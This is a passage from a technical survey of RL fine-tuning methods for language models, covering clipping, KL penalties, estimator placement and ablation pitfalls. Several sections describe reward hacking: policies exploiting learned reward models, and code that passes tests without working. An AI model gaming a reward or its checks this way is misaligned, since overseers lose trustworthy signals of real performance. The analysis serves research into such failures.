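They suggest that the aligned model already reasons reliably, so giving all tokens equal weight is unnecessary and may disturb good responses. Another possibility is that long failures dominate the update. If half the responses are correct and 2,000 tokens long, and the other half are wrong and 8,000 tokens long, the wrong responses contain 80% of the tokens. With per-token averaging, most of each update then goes toward lowering the probability of failed text. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Training also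 raised the aligned models' accuracy by only about two points in the team's baseline runs, which makes it hard to compare methods using one random seed.

Overlong filtering gives no weight to responses that hit the length limit, because they may have reached a correct answer with more space. *Tricks or Traps?* found that this helped clearly with a limit of 8,000 tokens but much less with 20,000. At the higher limit, most of the filtered responses were repeating the same text and would probably never have finished.

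All these comparisons of token weights used mathematics with verifiable rewards. The effect on preference training could differ, because many reward models are biased towards long responses. Per-response averaging would counteract this bias among responses with positive advantages, where it favours shorter ones, but would encourage the policy to lengthen responses with negative advantages. Per-token averaging would remove both incentives, so nothing would offset the reward model's bias.

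## Limiting how far the policy moves

The ratio clip and the KL penalty limit how far an update can move the policy. The clip keeps each token's probability near its value when the policy generated the responses, and the penalty keeps the policy near the reference model.

The clip resets with each batch, so it doesn't limit total drift. A token whose probability rises by 20% per batch goes from 0.01 to 0.06 in ten batches and to 0.38 in twenty, without exceeding the limit of $\varepsilon = 0.2$ in any batch. The KL penalty penalises total drift, but it may not prevent a large jump within one batch.

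### When the clip stops a gradient

At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, PPO's clipped objective works out as follows, with the smaller of the two products deciding the gradient:

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Smaller of the two | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Full |
| 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Full |
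| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

Clipping removes a token's contribution to the policy gradient only when the token's probability has already moved past the clipping limit in the direction its advantage favours. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) also describes this asymmetry.

In one of the two cases with a full gradient, the ratio has no upper bound. If a token's ratio reaches 10 and its advantage is negative, its gradient is ten times as large as it would be without the ratio. This rarely matters with freshly sampled responses, but it can with old ones.

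### How often clipping is active

Training is on-policy when the policy being updated is the one that generated the responses. With only a few small updates per batch, training stays close to on-policy, so clipping rarely takes effect.

Ahmadian and colleagues' preference runs fit this, since clipping affected less than 5% of the loss and removing it did no harm. Zheng and colleagues also found that the clipping threshold had little effect on their chat model, and that clipping did not stabilise training the way the KL penalty did.

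Reasoning recipes often make more updates per batch. *DAPO* (2025), the ByteDance recipe that builds on GRPO, samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and then makes 16 updates. By the last update, the policy has changed 15 times since it generated the responses, so more tokens should reach the clipping limits.

Clipping can also become more frequent during training. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports this for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on preferences with RLOO advantages. The paper replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty on the change in the ratio and keeps every other setting at a public code library's values. Reward rose quickly and then levelled off in the clipped run, but rose more slowly and almost linearly in the penalised run. The paper credits the penalty with preserving more of the base model's abilities. Slower learning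 could produce the same benefit, so a fairer test would compare the two models at equal KL divergence or retune the clipped run's learning rate.

### Rare tokens and Clip-Higher

A limit on the probability ratio affects rare and common tokens very differently. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token starts with a probability of 0.01 and has a positive advantage, its gradient becomes zero once its probability passes 0.012. A token that starts at 0.9 would have to pass 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit never applies to it.

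*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains what the ratio measures. The total variation distance between the old and new policies at one position is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the token probabilities, which equals

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|\rho(a) - 1|\,\big].$$

The clip uses $|\rho - 1|$ for only the sampled token, so it estimates this average from a single draw. If a token goes from 0.01 to 0.013 and the others shrink in proportion, the distance is only 0.003, yet the clip acts because the ratio is 1.3. If a token falls from 0.9 to 0.75, the clip does not act because the ratio is 0.83, even though the distance is 0.15.

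The *DAPO* team thought that the upper limit was making their policy too predictable. In their first PPO and GRPO runs on mathematics, entropy fell quickly and some groups of responses became nearly identical. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

Their remedy, Clip-Higher, sets the two limits separately. It raises the upper one from 1.2 to 1.28 but leaves the lower one at 0.8, because a wider lower limit could push the probability of rare tokens to zero. In one batch, a token with probability 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012, a small difference that compounds over many batches. If the token reached the upper limit in every batch, it would take about 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old rule and 16 under the new one.

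Clip-Higher kept entropy higher, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 36% to 38%. The reward was 1 or −1, and responses could reach 20,480 tokens. The two-point gain is weak evidence because the test has so few problems and each configuration has only one score. The team added its changes one after another, so Clip-Higher was tested with overlong responses already filtered out, and its effect could differ without that filter. The last change, dropping prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong, added eight points.

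The evidence about entropy is better. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) adopted the separate limits for long reasoning runs and also found that they helped retain entropy. The title of *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes effects consistent with that finding. Rare tokens reach both limits most easily, so the lower limit probably keeps them from disappearing and the upper limit keeps them from becoming common.

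*BandPO* (2026) computes the limits for each token from its probability and a cap on the divergence between the two policies. With total variation as the divergence and a cap of 0.02, for example, a token with probability 0.01 could rise to 0.03, a ratio of 3, while a token with probability 0.9 could rise only to 0.92, a ratio of 1.02. This lets rare tokens rise far more than Clip-Higher does, and blocks increases in common tokens that both PPO and Clip-Higher would allow.

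### KL penalties and entropy bonuses in chat training

Zheng and colleagues made the strongest claim for limiting the policy, calling policy constraints the key factor in making PPO work on preference rewards. They trained their chat model with several constraints in turn. All of them let training converge, but only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus kept it stable for long.

With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the measures of drift rose and then fell later in training, which did not happen when the team only scaled or clipped the rewards. The KL divergence from the starting policy stayed close to zero, although the team reports that responses improved significantly. Each further increase in the coefficient reduced both the drift and the reward.

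Part of this result follows from how the team measured stability, because one of the measures was KL divergence, which a KL penalty directly lowers. The lower reward also does not mean that the responses were worse, because these runs often exploited the reward model.

An entropy bonus adds the policy's entropy to the objective, to stop it from settling on a few phrases. The KL divergence already contains such a term:

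$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi_\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the entropy. A KL penalty therefore acts as an entropy bonus plus a penalty on tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability. Without the second term, the policy can increase the bonus by spreading probability over nonsense.

Zheng and colleagues had to cap the bonus because the optimiser otherwise kept increasing it. Their runs failed when they changed the cap by 10%. Even with a working cap, the bonus had no clear advantage over the KL penalty, which they recommend instead.

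### How large the KL coefficient should be

Anthropic reached a different conclusion about the penalty in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The team trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on preference rewards with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, and thought the penalty probably had very little effect and might be unnecessary. The KL divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was usually below 0.1. On the preference model's scale, a difference of 0.1 means that people would choose the higher-scoring response about 52.5% of the time.

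Judging by the size of the penalty, 0.001 was too small to restrain the policy. This is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' finding that 0.05 does restrain it.

The Anthropic team also found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which gives a way to estimate when a coefficient starts to matter. For small changes to the policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, while the reward grows in proportion to it. If the reward gain is $a\sqrt{K}$ at a divergence of $K$, the penalised gain is $a\sqrt{K} - \beta K$, which is largest at

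$$K = \frac{a^2}{4\beta^2}.$$

Suppose $a = 0.3$, so a divergence of 100 raises the reward by 3 points. At $\beta = 0.05$ the best divergence is 9. At $\beta = 0.001$ it is 22,500, far beyond the range where the square-root rule could hold, so the penalty would not stop the policy from moving further during any normal run. Doubling $\beta$ cuts the best divergence to a quarter.

Without an effective penalty, Anthropic's policies learned to exploit the preference model. The team split its comparison data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used only one as the reward. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the model that supplied the reward gave higher scores than the other. Larger preference models were harder to exploit. The smaller policies were harder to stabilise, and the team stopped some runs early. Large preference models and early stopping can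 therefore partly replace a KL penalty.

The most direct evidence on the penalty coefficient comes from human ratings in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), where the best values were about 0.01 to 0.02, and 0 and 2 both gave poor results. The penalty helped even though the runs also mixed in ordinary pretraining text, which already discourages drift.

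These coefficients aren't directly comparable across studies, because their strength depends on the scale of the reward.

### KL in the reward or in the loss

PPO for preferences normally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, and GRPO adds it to the loss. Calculating the exact divergence over all possible responses is impossible, so both estimate it from the sampled tokens. With $u_t = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, the two most common estimators are

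$$\text{K1}_t = -\log u_t, \qquad \text{K3}_t = u_t - 1 - \log u_t.$$

Since $u_t$ averages 1 over tokens sampled from the policy, the estimators have the same average. K3 is never negative and usually varies less:

| Policy's probability | Reference model's probability | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | −3.00 | 16.00 |

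An estimator with the right average can still produce the wrong gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write the gradient of the average divergence as two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\Big]$$

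The first part comes from how the estimate changes for a given response $y$, and the second from how the mix of responses the policy writes changes. Adding the estimate to the loss gives only the first part, and subtracting it from the reward gives only the second.

For K1, the first part averages zero, so K1 gives the correct gradient in the reward but adds only noise, and no penalty, in the loss. K3 gives an incorrect gradient in either place. To see how this affects training, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with verifiable rewards. They used RLOO advantages, responses of up to 1,024 tokens and coefficients from 0.05 to 1.

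| Estimator and placement | Average gradient, on-policy | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Incorrect | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |
| K3 in the loss | That of a different divergence | Stable |

The last row of the numerical example suggests why K3 fails when used in the reward. The policy gives the token a much lower probability than the reference model does, so a KL penalty should push that probability up. K1 is negative there, which raises the token's reward. K3 instead gives a penalty of 16, which pushes the probability down further and makes the next penalty larger. Shah and colleagues, however, attribute the collapse to the large bias and variance of the gradient.

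K3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, trains stably because its average gradient at each token equals that of the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. This mainly penalises the policy for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference model. PPO's penalty is meant to limit the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which penalises the policy for generating tokens that are unlikely under the reference model.

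The difference could matter for reward hacking. Suppose the policy finds a token that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and raises its probability from one in a million to 0.5 while the other tokens shrink in proportion. The reverse divergence at that position is about 6.2, but the forward divergence is only 0.69. At the same coefficient, GRPO's penalty should therefore do less to prevent such exploits. Shah and colleagues used verifiable rewards, so their runs do not test this.

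K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss on every evaluation. At a coefficient of 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the averages were 16% and 4%. The correct gradient may not be the only reason. The same coefficient can restrain the policy by different amounts in the two placements, and smaller coefficients gave better results in both, so K1 may have done better partly because it restrained the policy less.

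### Why reasoning recipes drop the KL penalty

*DAPO*, like many other reasoning recipes, omits the KL term. It argues that preference training aims to adjust a model without moving it far from its starting point, whereas a model learning long reasoning has to move a long way.

Response length is another reason, because the total penalty grows with the number of tokens. Suppose the policy's divergence from the reference model averages 0.05 per token and the penalty coefficient is 0.01. The penalty is then 0.15 for a 300-token chat answer but 5 for a 10,000-token chain of thought. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a penalty of 5 exceeds the difference of 2 between them. Staying close to the reference model, or writing less, would then raise the total reward more than solving the problem. Averaging the penalty over tokens in the loss, as GRPO does, avoids this effect.

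Neither reason justifies dropping the penalty when the reward model is learned. The penalty also discourages the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors, which is the reason the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for including it in preference training. *DAPO* avoided that problem by replacing the reward model with an automatic check. The poor human ratings OpenAI got with a penalty coefficient of 0 and Anthropic's diverging preference models suggest that the problem remains for policies trained on learned scores.

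The penalty may still help when the reward is verifiable, because an automatic check can have loopholes. For example, a program can pass a set of software tests without doing its job. The penalty could slow the discovery of such loopholes, but it would also slow the learning of legitimate solutions that the starting policy rarely writes.

### Ratios for single tokens and whole responses

The ratio determines when clipping applies. Lambert explains that it also reweights responses from the old policy so that they can stand in for responses from the current one, a technique called importance sampling. If the current policy is twice as likely to produce a response as the old one was, that response should count twice.

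The exact weight for a complete response is the product of its tokens' ratios. PPO instead weights each token by its own ratio, which ignores how the earlier tokens changed the chance of reaching that point. The exact weight is usually too noisy to use. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the product is about 21,000 if every ratio is 1.01 and about 0.00004 if every ratio is 0.99. According to Shah and colleagues, this variance is why long responses are hard to correct at the level of the whole sequence.

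A compromise is to take the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$\rho_{\text{seq}} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\right)^{1/T}$$

In the two examples, this gives 1.01 and 0.99. The program can then clip a whole response at once, which suits methods that give every token the same advantage. But it can no longer clip a single token whose probability has moved too far while still training on the others.

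Sequence ratios also need much narrower clipping limits than token ratios. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The logarithm of their geometric mean over 1,000 tokens then has a standard deviation of only 0.003, so limits of 0.8 and 1.2 would almost never apply. An experiment that replaces token ratios with sequence ratios but leaves $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 therefore also effectively disables clipping.

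### Stale responses and mismatched probabilities

Large training systems often generate responses and update the policy at the same time to keep processors busy. By the time a response is used for training, the policy that generated it may be many updates old. The ratios then move further from 1, clipping discards more tokens, and neither clipping nor the token ratios fully correct for the difference between the old and current policies.

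Zheng and colleagues tested an extreme form of staleness in chat training by keeping the old policy fixed at the reference model for the whole run. Training only fluctuated in its later stages, though they had expected severe damage. Adding a KL penalty made training steadier but the final policy worse. Both effects make sense if the ratio measures the change from the reference model, because the clip then limits total drift. Once a token's probability is 20% above its starting value, a positive advantage can't raise it further.

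Shah and colleagues tested how stale responses affect training with verifiable rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a number puzzle, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The asynchrony level, which sets how far generation may lag behind the updates, was 5, 10 or 20. They repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at a level of 10. Training was unstable without a KL penalty. On Countdown, a coefficient of 0.005 stabilised training with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. Training remained unstable with K1 in the loss or K3 in the reward, as it had been with fresh responses.

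The penalty probably helps because it keeps both the old and the current policy near the same fixed model, and so near each other. A small penalty may therefore be worth keeping in reasoning projects even when the reward can't be exploited. Any loss in performance from the penalty may also be avoidable, since Shah and colleagues note that regularly resetting the reference model to a more recent policy can close the gap with penalty-free training.

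The two probabilities in the ratio can differ even when the current weights generated the response. Many systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and small numerical differences between them give the same weights slightly different outputs. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.010 in the generating program and 0.013 in the training program. If the ratio uses the stored probability from generation, it is 1.3 before any update, and clipping removes the token's contribution to the gradient if its advantage is positive.

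Recomputing the old probabilities with the training program brings the ratio back to 1, but the responses still come from a slightly different policy, and the ratio no longer reflects that difference. The training program can correct for this by multiplying each token's loss by its own probability for the token divided by the generating program's. Capping this weight keeps a few rare tokens from dominating the update. The program can then compute the clipping ratio separately, using only its own probabilities.

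## How the components interact, and why ablations disagree

Adding Clip-Higher raised *DAPO*'s score on the 2024 AIME by 2 points, while removing it from *VAPO*'s recipe lowered the score on the same test by 14. Both teams used the same clipping limits and started from Qwen2.5-32B. Both results can be right, because the effect of a component depends on the rest of the recipe.

### VAPO's seven changes

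VAPO makes seven changes to PPO. Five are value pretraining, separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy (decoupled GAE), the length-adaptive $\lambda$, Clip-Higher and averaging the loss over tokens. The sixth is group sampling, which draws 16 responses to each of 512 prompts instead of one response to each of 8,192, so the total number of responses stays the same. The seventh is an extra loss, weighted at 0.1, that raises the log-probability of every token in correct responses.

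The team trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards and removed each change in turn. Each score is an average over 32 attempts at every problem in the 2024 AIME.

| Recipe | Score (%) | Drop from full VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 | – |
| Without group sampling | 55 | 5 |
| Without the extra loss on correct responses | 54 | 6 |
| Without averaging over tokens | 53 | 7 |
| Without Clip-Higher | 46 | 14 |
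| Without length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45 | 15 |
| Without decoupled GAE | 33 | 27 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 | 49 |
| Plain PPO | 5 | 55 |

The seven drops add up to 123 points, but removing all seven changes lowers the score by only 55, so the drops don't measure each component's share of the gain. Without value pretraining, training collapsed as it did in plain PPO, where responses became much shorter and the policy answered without reasoning. The other six changes then added only 6 points to plain PPO's score. The 49-point drop from removing value pretraining therefore shows how much the other changes depend on it, not how much it would add on its own. In Yuan and colleagues' VC-PPO experiments, adding value pretraining to plain PPO raised the AIME score by 24 points, and some of that may have come from a higher $\lambda$.

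Removing one change can also alter the effect of another. Without decoupled GAE, the critic and the policy have to share one $\lambda$. If the shared value was 0.95, the run without decoupled GAE also lost the length-adaptive rule, and its 27-point drop reflects the loss of both.

The extra loss may partly make up for a low $\lambda$, because it reinforces every token of a correct response equally, including the early tokens that get almost none of the final reward directly under VAPO's rule. If so, it would add less than 6 points in a recipe with $\lambda = 1$.

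### Adding a component or removing one

An add-one experiment starts from a simple baseline and adds a component. A leave-one-out experiment starts from a full recipe and removes it. Suppose a baseline scores 10, and adding components A and B together raises it to 50. The two designs agree about A only if A and B work independently:

| How A and B interact | A alone | B alone | Both | Gain from adding A | Loss from removing A |
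|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They work independently | 30 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Each needs the other | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Either is enough | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

Leave-one-out ablations remove one component at a time. If two components work only together, removing either one loses the whole gain, so the gain is counted twice. This is how VAPO's drops can add up to more than 55. If either component is enough on its own, removing just one changes nothing, so both look useless even though removing both would lose the whole gain.

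The two results for Clip-Higher fit the case where one component depends on others. The VAPO paper reports that its policy's entropy fell lower than DAPO's late in training, so VAPO may rely more on Clip-Higher to preserve entropy. VAPO also uses a critic, unlike DAPO, and chance may explain part of the gap between the two results.

Many studies, including *DAPO*, add components one after another and report the score after each step. The credit each component gets then depends on the order in which they were added. In the "either is enough" case, whichever component comes first gets all 40 points.

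Testing every combination of seven changes would take 128 training runs, far too many for a 32-billion-parameter model. Engstrom and colleagues could test every combination of four because their networks were tiny. After a leave-one-out study, checking a suspected interaction between two changes takes only one more run, with both removed, because the study already includes the full recipe and the runs that remove each change alone.

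Tuning also favours whichever recipe the researchers started from. If they tuned the learning rate and clipping limits for the full recipe, a variant with one part missing runs on settings that weren't chosen for it. Retuning the variant might recover some of the lost performance.

### VAPO against a different baseline

Wang and colleagues, who developed TPPO, used VAPO as a baseline and found no overall gain over PPO. On average over seven mathematics benchmarks, VAPO scored 2.6 points lower than PPO with Qwen3-4B-Base and the same as PPO with Qwen3-8B-Base. The tie depends on Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, where VAPO led by 6.6 points. On the other six benchmarks, it trailed by an average of 1.1 points.

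The experiments differ in several ways:

| | VAPO's own experiments | TPPO's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base |
| Test | AIME 2024 | Seven mathematics benchmarks |
| Plain PPO's $\lambda$ | 0.95 | 1 |
| Plain PPO's critic starts from | A reward model | Not stated |
| Value pretraining in VAPO | 50 steps | None mentioned |
| Responses per batch | 8,192 | 512 |
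| Policy updates per batch | Probably 16 | 2 |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the PPO baselines. VAPO's plain PPO had a critic that undervalued unfinished text and a $\lambda$ that kept the final reward from reaching most of the response. Wang and colleagues' PPO trained its critic on the full return, so it did not need decoupled GAE. It also sampled eight responses per prompt and, according to the formula in their paper, averaged the loss over tokens. Of VAPO's seven changes, their description of the VAPO baseline mentions only three that their PPO lacked: the length-adaptive rule, Clip-Higher and the extra loss on correct responses.

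The length-adaptive rule also raises $\lambda$ for one baseline and lowers it for the other. For a 4,000-token response, VAPO's setting gives the policy a $\lambda$ of 0.995, which looks much further ahead than 0.95 but less far than 1. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 makes the policy rely on later predictions from a critic that barely tracked progress.

Clip-Higher also had less opportunity to help, because fewer tokens should reach the clipping limits with two updates per batch than with 16. Response length may also matter. Wang and colleagues capped training responses at 8,192 tokens, while *DAPO* allowed 20,480, and *VAPO* reports matching *DAPO*'s experimental setup.

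The TPPO comparison suggests that VAPO's 55-point lead over PPO depends heavily on which version of PPO is the baseline, though it does not refute VAPO's ablations. Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 48.1% from the same base model using PPO with $\lambda = 1$. VAPO's lead over that result is about 12 points, although the two projects used different training data.

### Combinations in chat training

Zheng and colleagues tested combinations of reward, advantage and value changes on their 7-billion-parameter chat model, using preference rewards. Two combinations converged. One divided the rewards by a running standard deviation and clipped the value loss. The other normalised and clipped both the rewards and the advantages, and left the value loss unchanged. Changing the advantages while clipping the value loss caused conflicts, so they advise against combining the two.

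They do not explain the conflict, but the mechanics suggest a possible reason. Clipping the value loss slows the critic's learning, so its errors stay in the advantages for longer. Clipping the advantages then shrinks the largest ones, whether they come from the critic's errors or from unusually good responses.

Reward scaling and value clipping interact because the clipping threshold is in units of reward. Dividing the rewards by 4 makes a fixed threshold four times as loose relative to their spread. Reward scaling can therefore change training when the value loss is clipped, even though Zheng and colleagues found that it did nothing useful on its own.

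PPO-max, the final recipe in "Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I: PPO", combines reward normalisation and clipping with value-loss clipping, a KL penalty and a pretrained critic. Whether two changes conflict may depend on what else keeps the policy stable.

The starting model matters too. When Zheng and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning and ran PPO directly on the pretrained model, it lost much of its language ability, and they concluded that fine-tuning was indispensable. The VAPO team also skipped supervised fine-tuning, but their training worked. The kind of reward is a likely reason for the difference. A pretrained model's replies may look little like the responses the reward model was trained on, so the reward model's scores may be unreliable, while an automatic check can still recognise a correct answer. The VAPO team also started from a larger and newer model.

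Two reward models with similar accuracy can lead to different PPO results. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained for 200 steps was nearly as accurate as one trained for a full pass over the data, but PPO gave poor results with the 200-step model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) also considers whether better reward models and different training prompts affect PPO's performance, separately from the algorithm.

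### The same additions on dialogue and code

The same change to PPO can make almost no difference with a preference reward but a large difference with a verifiable reward. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, added three components to PPO one after another: advantage whitening, a batch size larger than the original 64, and a reference model updated as a moving average of the policy's weights.

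For dialogue, they trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons and scored the responses with a separate reward model. For code, they trained CodeLlama-34B on competitive programming problems from APPS and CodeContest. Programs that passed all the tests earned a reward of 10, and the rest earned 0. The APPS columns show the share of problems solved within 5 attempts, and the CodeContest column shows the share solved within 1,000.

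| Recipe | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory (%) | APPS, competition level (%) | CodeContest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no PPO | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| + whitened advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

On dialogue, plain PPO achieved about 94% of the total gain, and whitening, a larger batch and a moving reference model contributed the rest. On introductory APPS problems, plain PPO made the model much worse. Adding whitening raised the score by 20 points, which only brought the model back to where it had started. The larger batch and moving reference model then took it 6 points above the starting model.

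The two experiments differed in model size as well as the kind of reward, with the code model nearly five times as large. The size of the reward may also have contributed. Xu and colleagues' program clipped the value loss. If the threshold was the common 0.2, the critic's predictions could move by only about 0.2 per batch on a scale from 0 to 10. The advantages would then have kept a large shared error for many batches, which whitening would have removed by subtracting the mean. Part of the benefit of whitening would therefore have come from correcting a problem caused by value clipping.

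The order of the additions matters here too. Xu and colleagues tested whitening only with the small batch, and they tested the larger batch only with whitening already added. A larger batch alone might have prevented some of the damage to plain PPO.

The moving reference model loosens the KL penalty, because the policy is penalised mostly for its recent changes rather than its total drift. Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed reference can hold the model too close to its starting point on hard tasks, which fits the code results. With a learned reward, the looser penalty could make reward hacking easier. The dialogue score rose by only 0.002, which is little evidence of either benefit or harm.

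These additions also affect how PPO compares with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. An iterative version of DPO keeps generating new pairs from the current policy. On dialogue, plain PPO already scored higher (0.706) than both DPO (0.611) and iterative DPO (0.678). On introductory APPS problems, iterative DPO solved 34.2%, far above plain PPO's 18.0% but below the full recipe's 44.4%. If the paper had tested only plain PPO, iterative DPO would have come out ahead on APPS.

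Baselines also inherit settings from existing software. Xu and colleagues built their PPO on DeepSpeed-Chat, a public training program, and kept its GAE and value clipping. Liu, Chen and colleagues found another example in open-source PPO code, the division by response length. Papers that compare a new method with "PPO" may therefore be comparing it with quite different algorithms.

Settings can differ even within one paper. Wang and colleagues set the critic's learning rate to four times the policy's for mathematics, where they used the Slime library, and ten times the policy's for code, where they used veRL.

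### Final level or speed

Short experiments can mistake a faster method for a better one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to separate the two. They fitted each training run with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the share of correct responses to unseen problems after compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting share. $A$ is the share the curve approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and a larger $B$ makes the curve steeper.

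Suppose two recipes start at 0.2 and both have $B = 2$. The first has a final level of 0.55 and gets halfway there after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a final level of 0.61 but takes 3,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 2,000 hours the first leads by 0.48 to 0.33. They draw level at about 7,000 hours, and after 16,000 the second leads by 0.60 to 0.55. Someone who stopped the ablation at 2,000 hours would therefore pick the recipe with the lower final level.

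Khatri and colleagues mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with verifiable rewards, no KL penalty and up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning. Starting from a baseline similar to GRPO with Clip-Higher, they tested changes for about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours.

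Two changes looked very important in the first stage and much less so in the second:

| Change | Effect when added to the baseline | Effect when removed from ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the output layer in 32-bit precision | Final level rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference |
| Replacing the clipped loss with CISPO | Much higher final level | Similar final level, but $B$ fell from 2.01 to 1.77 |

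A mismatch between the generating and training programs can make the clipped loss drop a token's gradient, and the higher precision reduces that mismatch. CISPO caps the probability ratio and uses it as a fixed weight, so a token still contributes to the update when its ratio is too high. The two changes therefore protect against some of the same errors, which would explain why ScaleRL can do without either one.

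They may still be worth keeping. On Llama-4 Scout, a larger model that activates only part of its network for each token, the higher precision helped even with CISPO. Khatri and colleagues also found that CISPO was much less sensitive to its clipping threshold than the clipped loss was.

Several disputed details made little difference to final performance. Results were similar whether advantages were divided by the group's standard deviation, the batch's, or neither. The way the loss was averaged mainly affected how quickly performance improved. Some of the disagreement between smaller studies, including the dependence on setup that *Tricks or Traps?* found, may therefore come from comparing methods partway through training.

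Larger batches slowed early progress but raised final performance. Raising the limit on generated text from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens had the same effect. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32, with the total number of responses fixed, left the performance curves almost unchanged. This is consistent with VAPO's 5-point loss without group sampling, because that ablation cut the number of responses per prompt from 16 to one.

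The second-stage comparison of speeds assumes that the final levels are equal. Khatri and colleagues averaged the final level $A$ over all the runs, refitted the curves with that value, and then compared the speeds $B$. If a change slightly lowered the final level, it would appear as slower learning in the refitted curve.

ScaleRL has no critic, so its experiments don't test value pretraining, GAE or critic design at large scale. Most of the evidence on those parts comes from much shorter runs. For example, Yuan and colleagues compared different lengths of value pretraining after only 100 steps of PPO, too few to show whether the differences would last.

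Even a good fit may not reveal the final level. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the curve usually flattens only late in training, after most runs with limited compute have stopped. Before that, a formula with no ceiling fits about as well:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}}\log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

where $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of compute. Both formulas explained more than 99% of the variation in the fitted part of the runs, on average. Their predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but predictions for coding and planning varied more. Khatri and colleagues' main forecasts stayed within that range, since they predicted results at 16,000 GPU-hours from the first 8,000, and at 100,000 from the first 50,000.

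### Few runs and selected checkpoints

Khatri and colleagues repeated ScaleRL three times and estimated a margin of error of 0.02 for the final level. The 0.09 gain from higher precision is well outside that margin. PPO variants in smaller studies often differ by only a point or two, and most of those studies ran each variant once.

*VAPO* also reports three repeats of its full recipe, with peak scores of 60% to 61%, but no repeats of the ablated versions. Scores for the ablated versions may vary more, because several of the removed components were meant to keep training stable.

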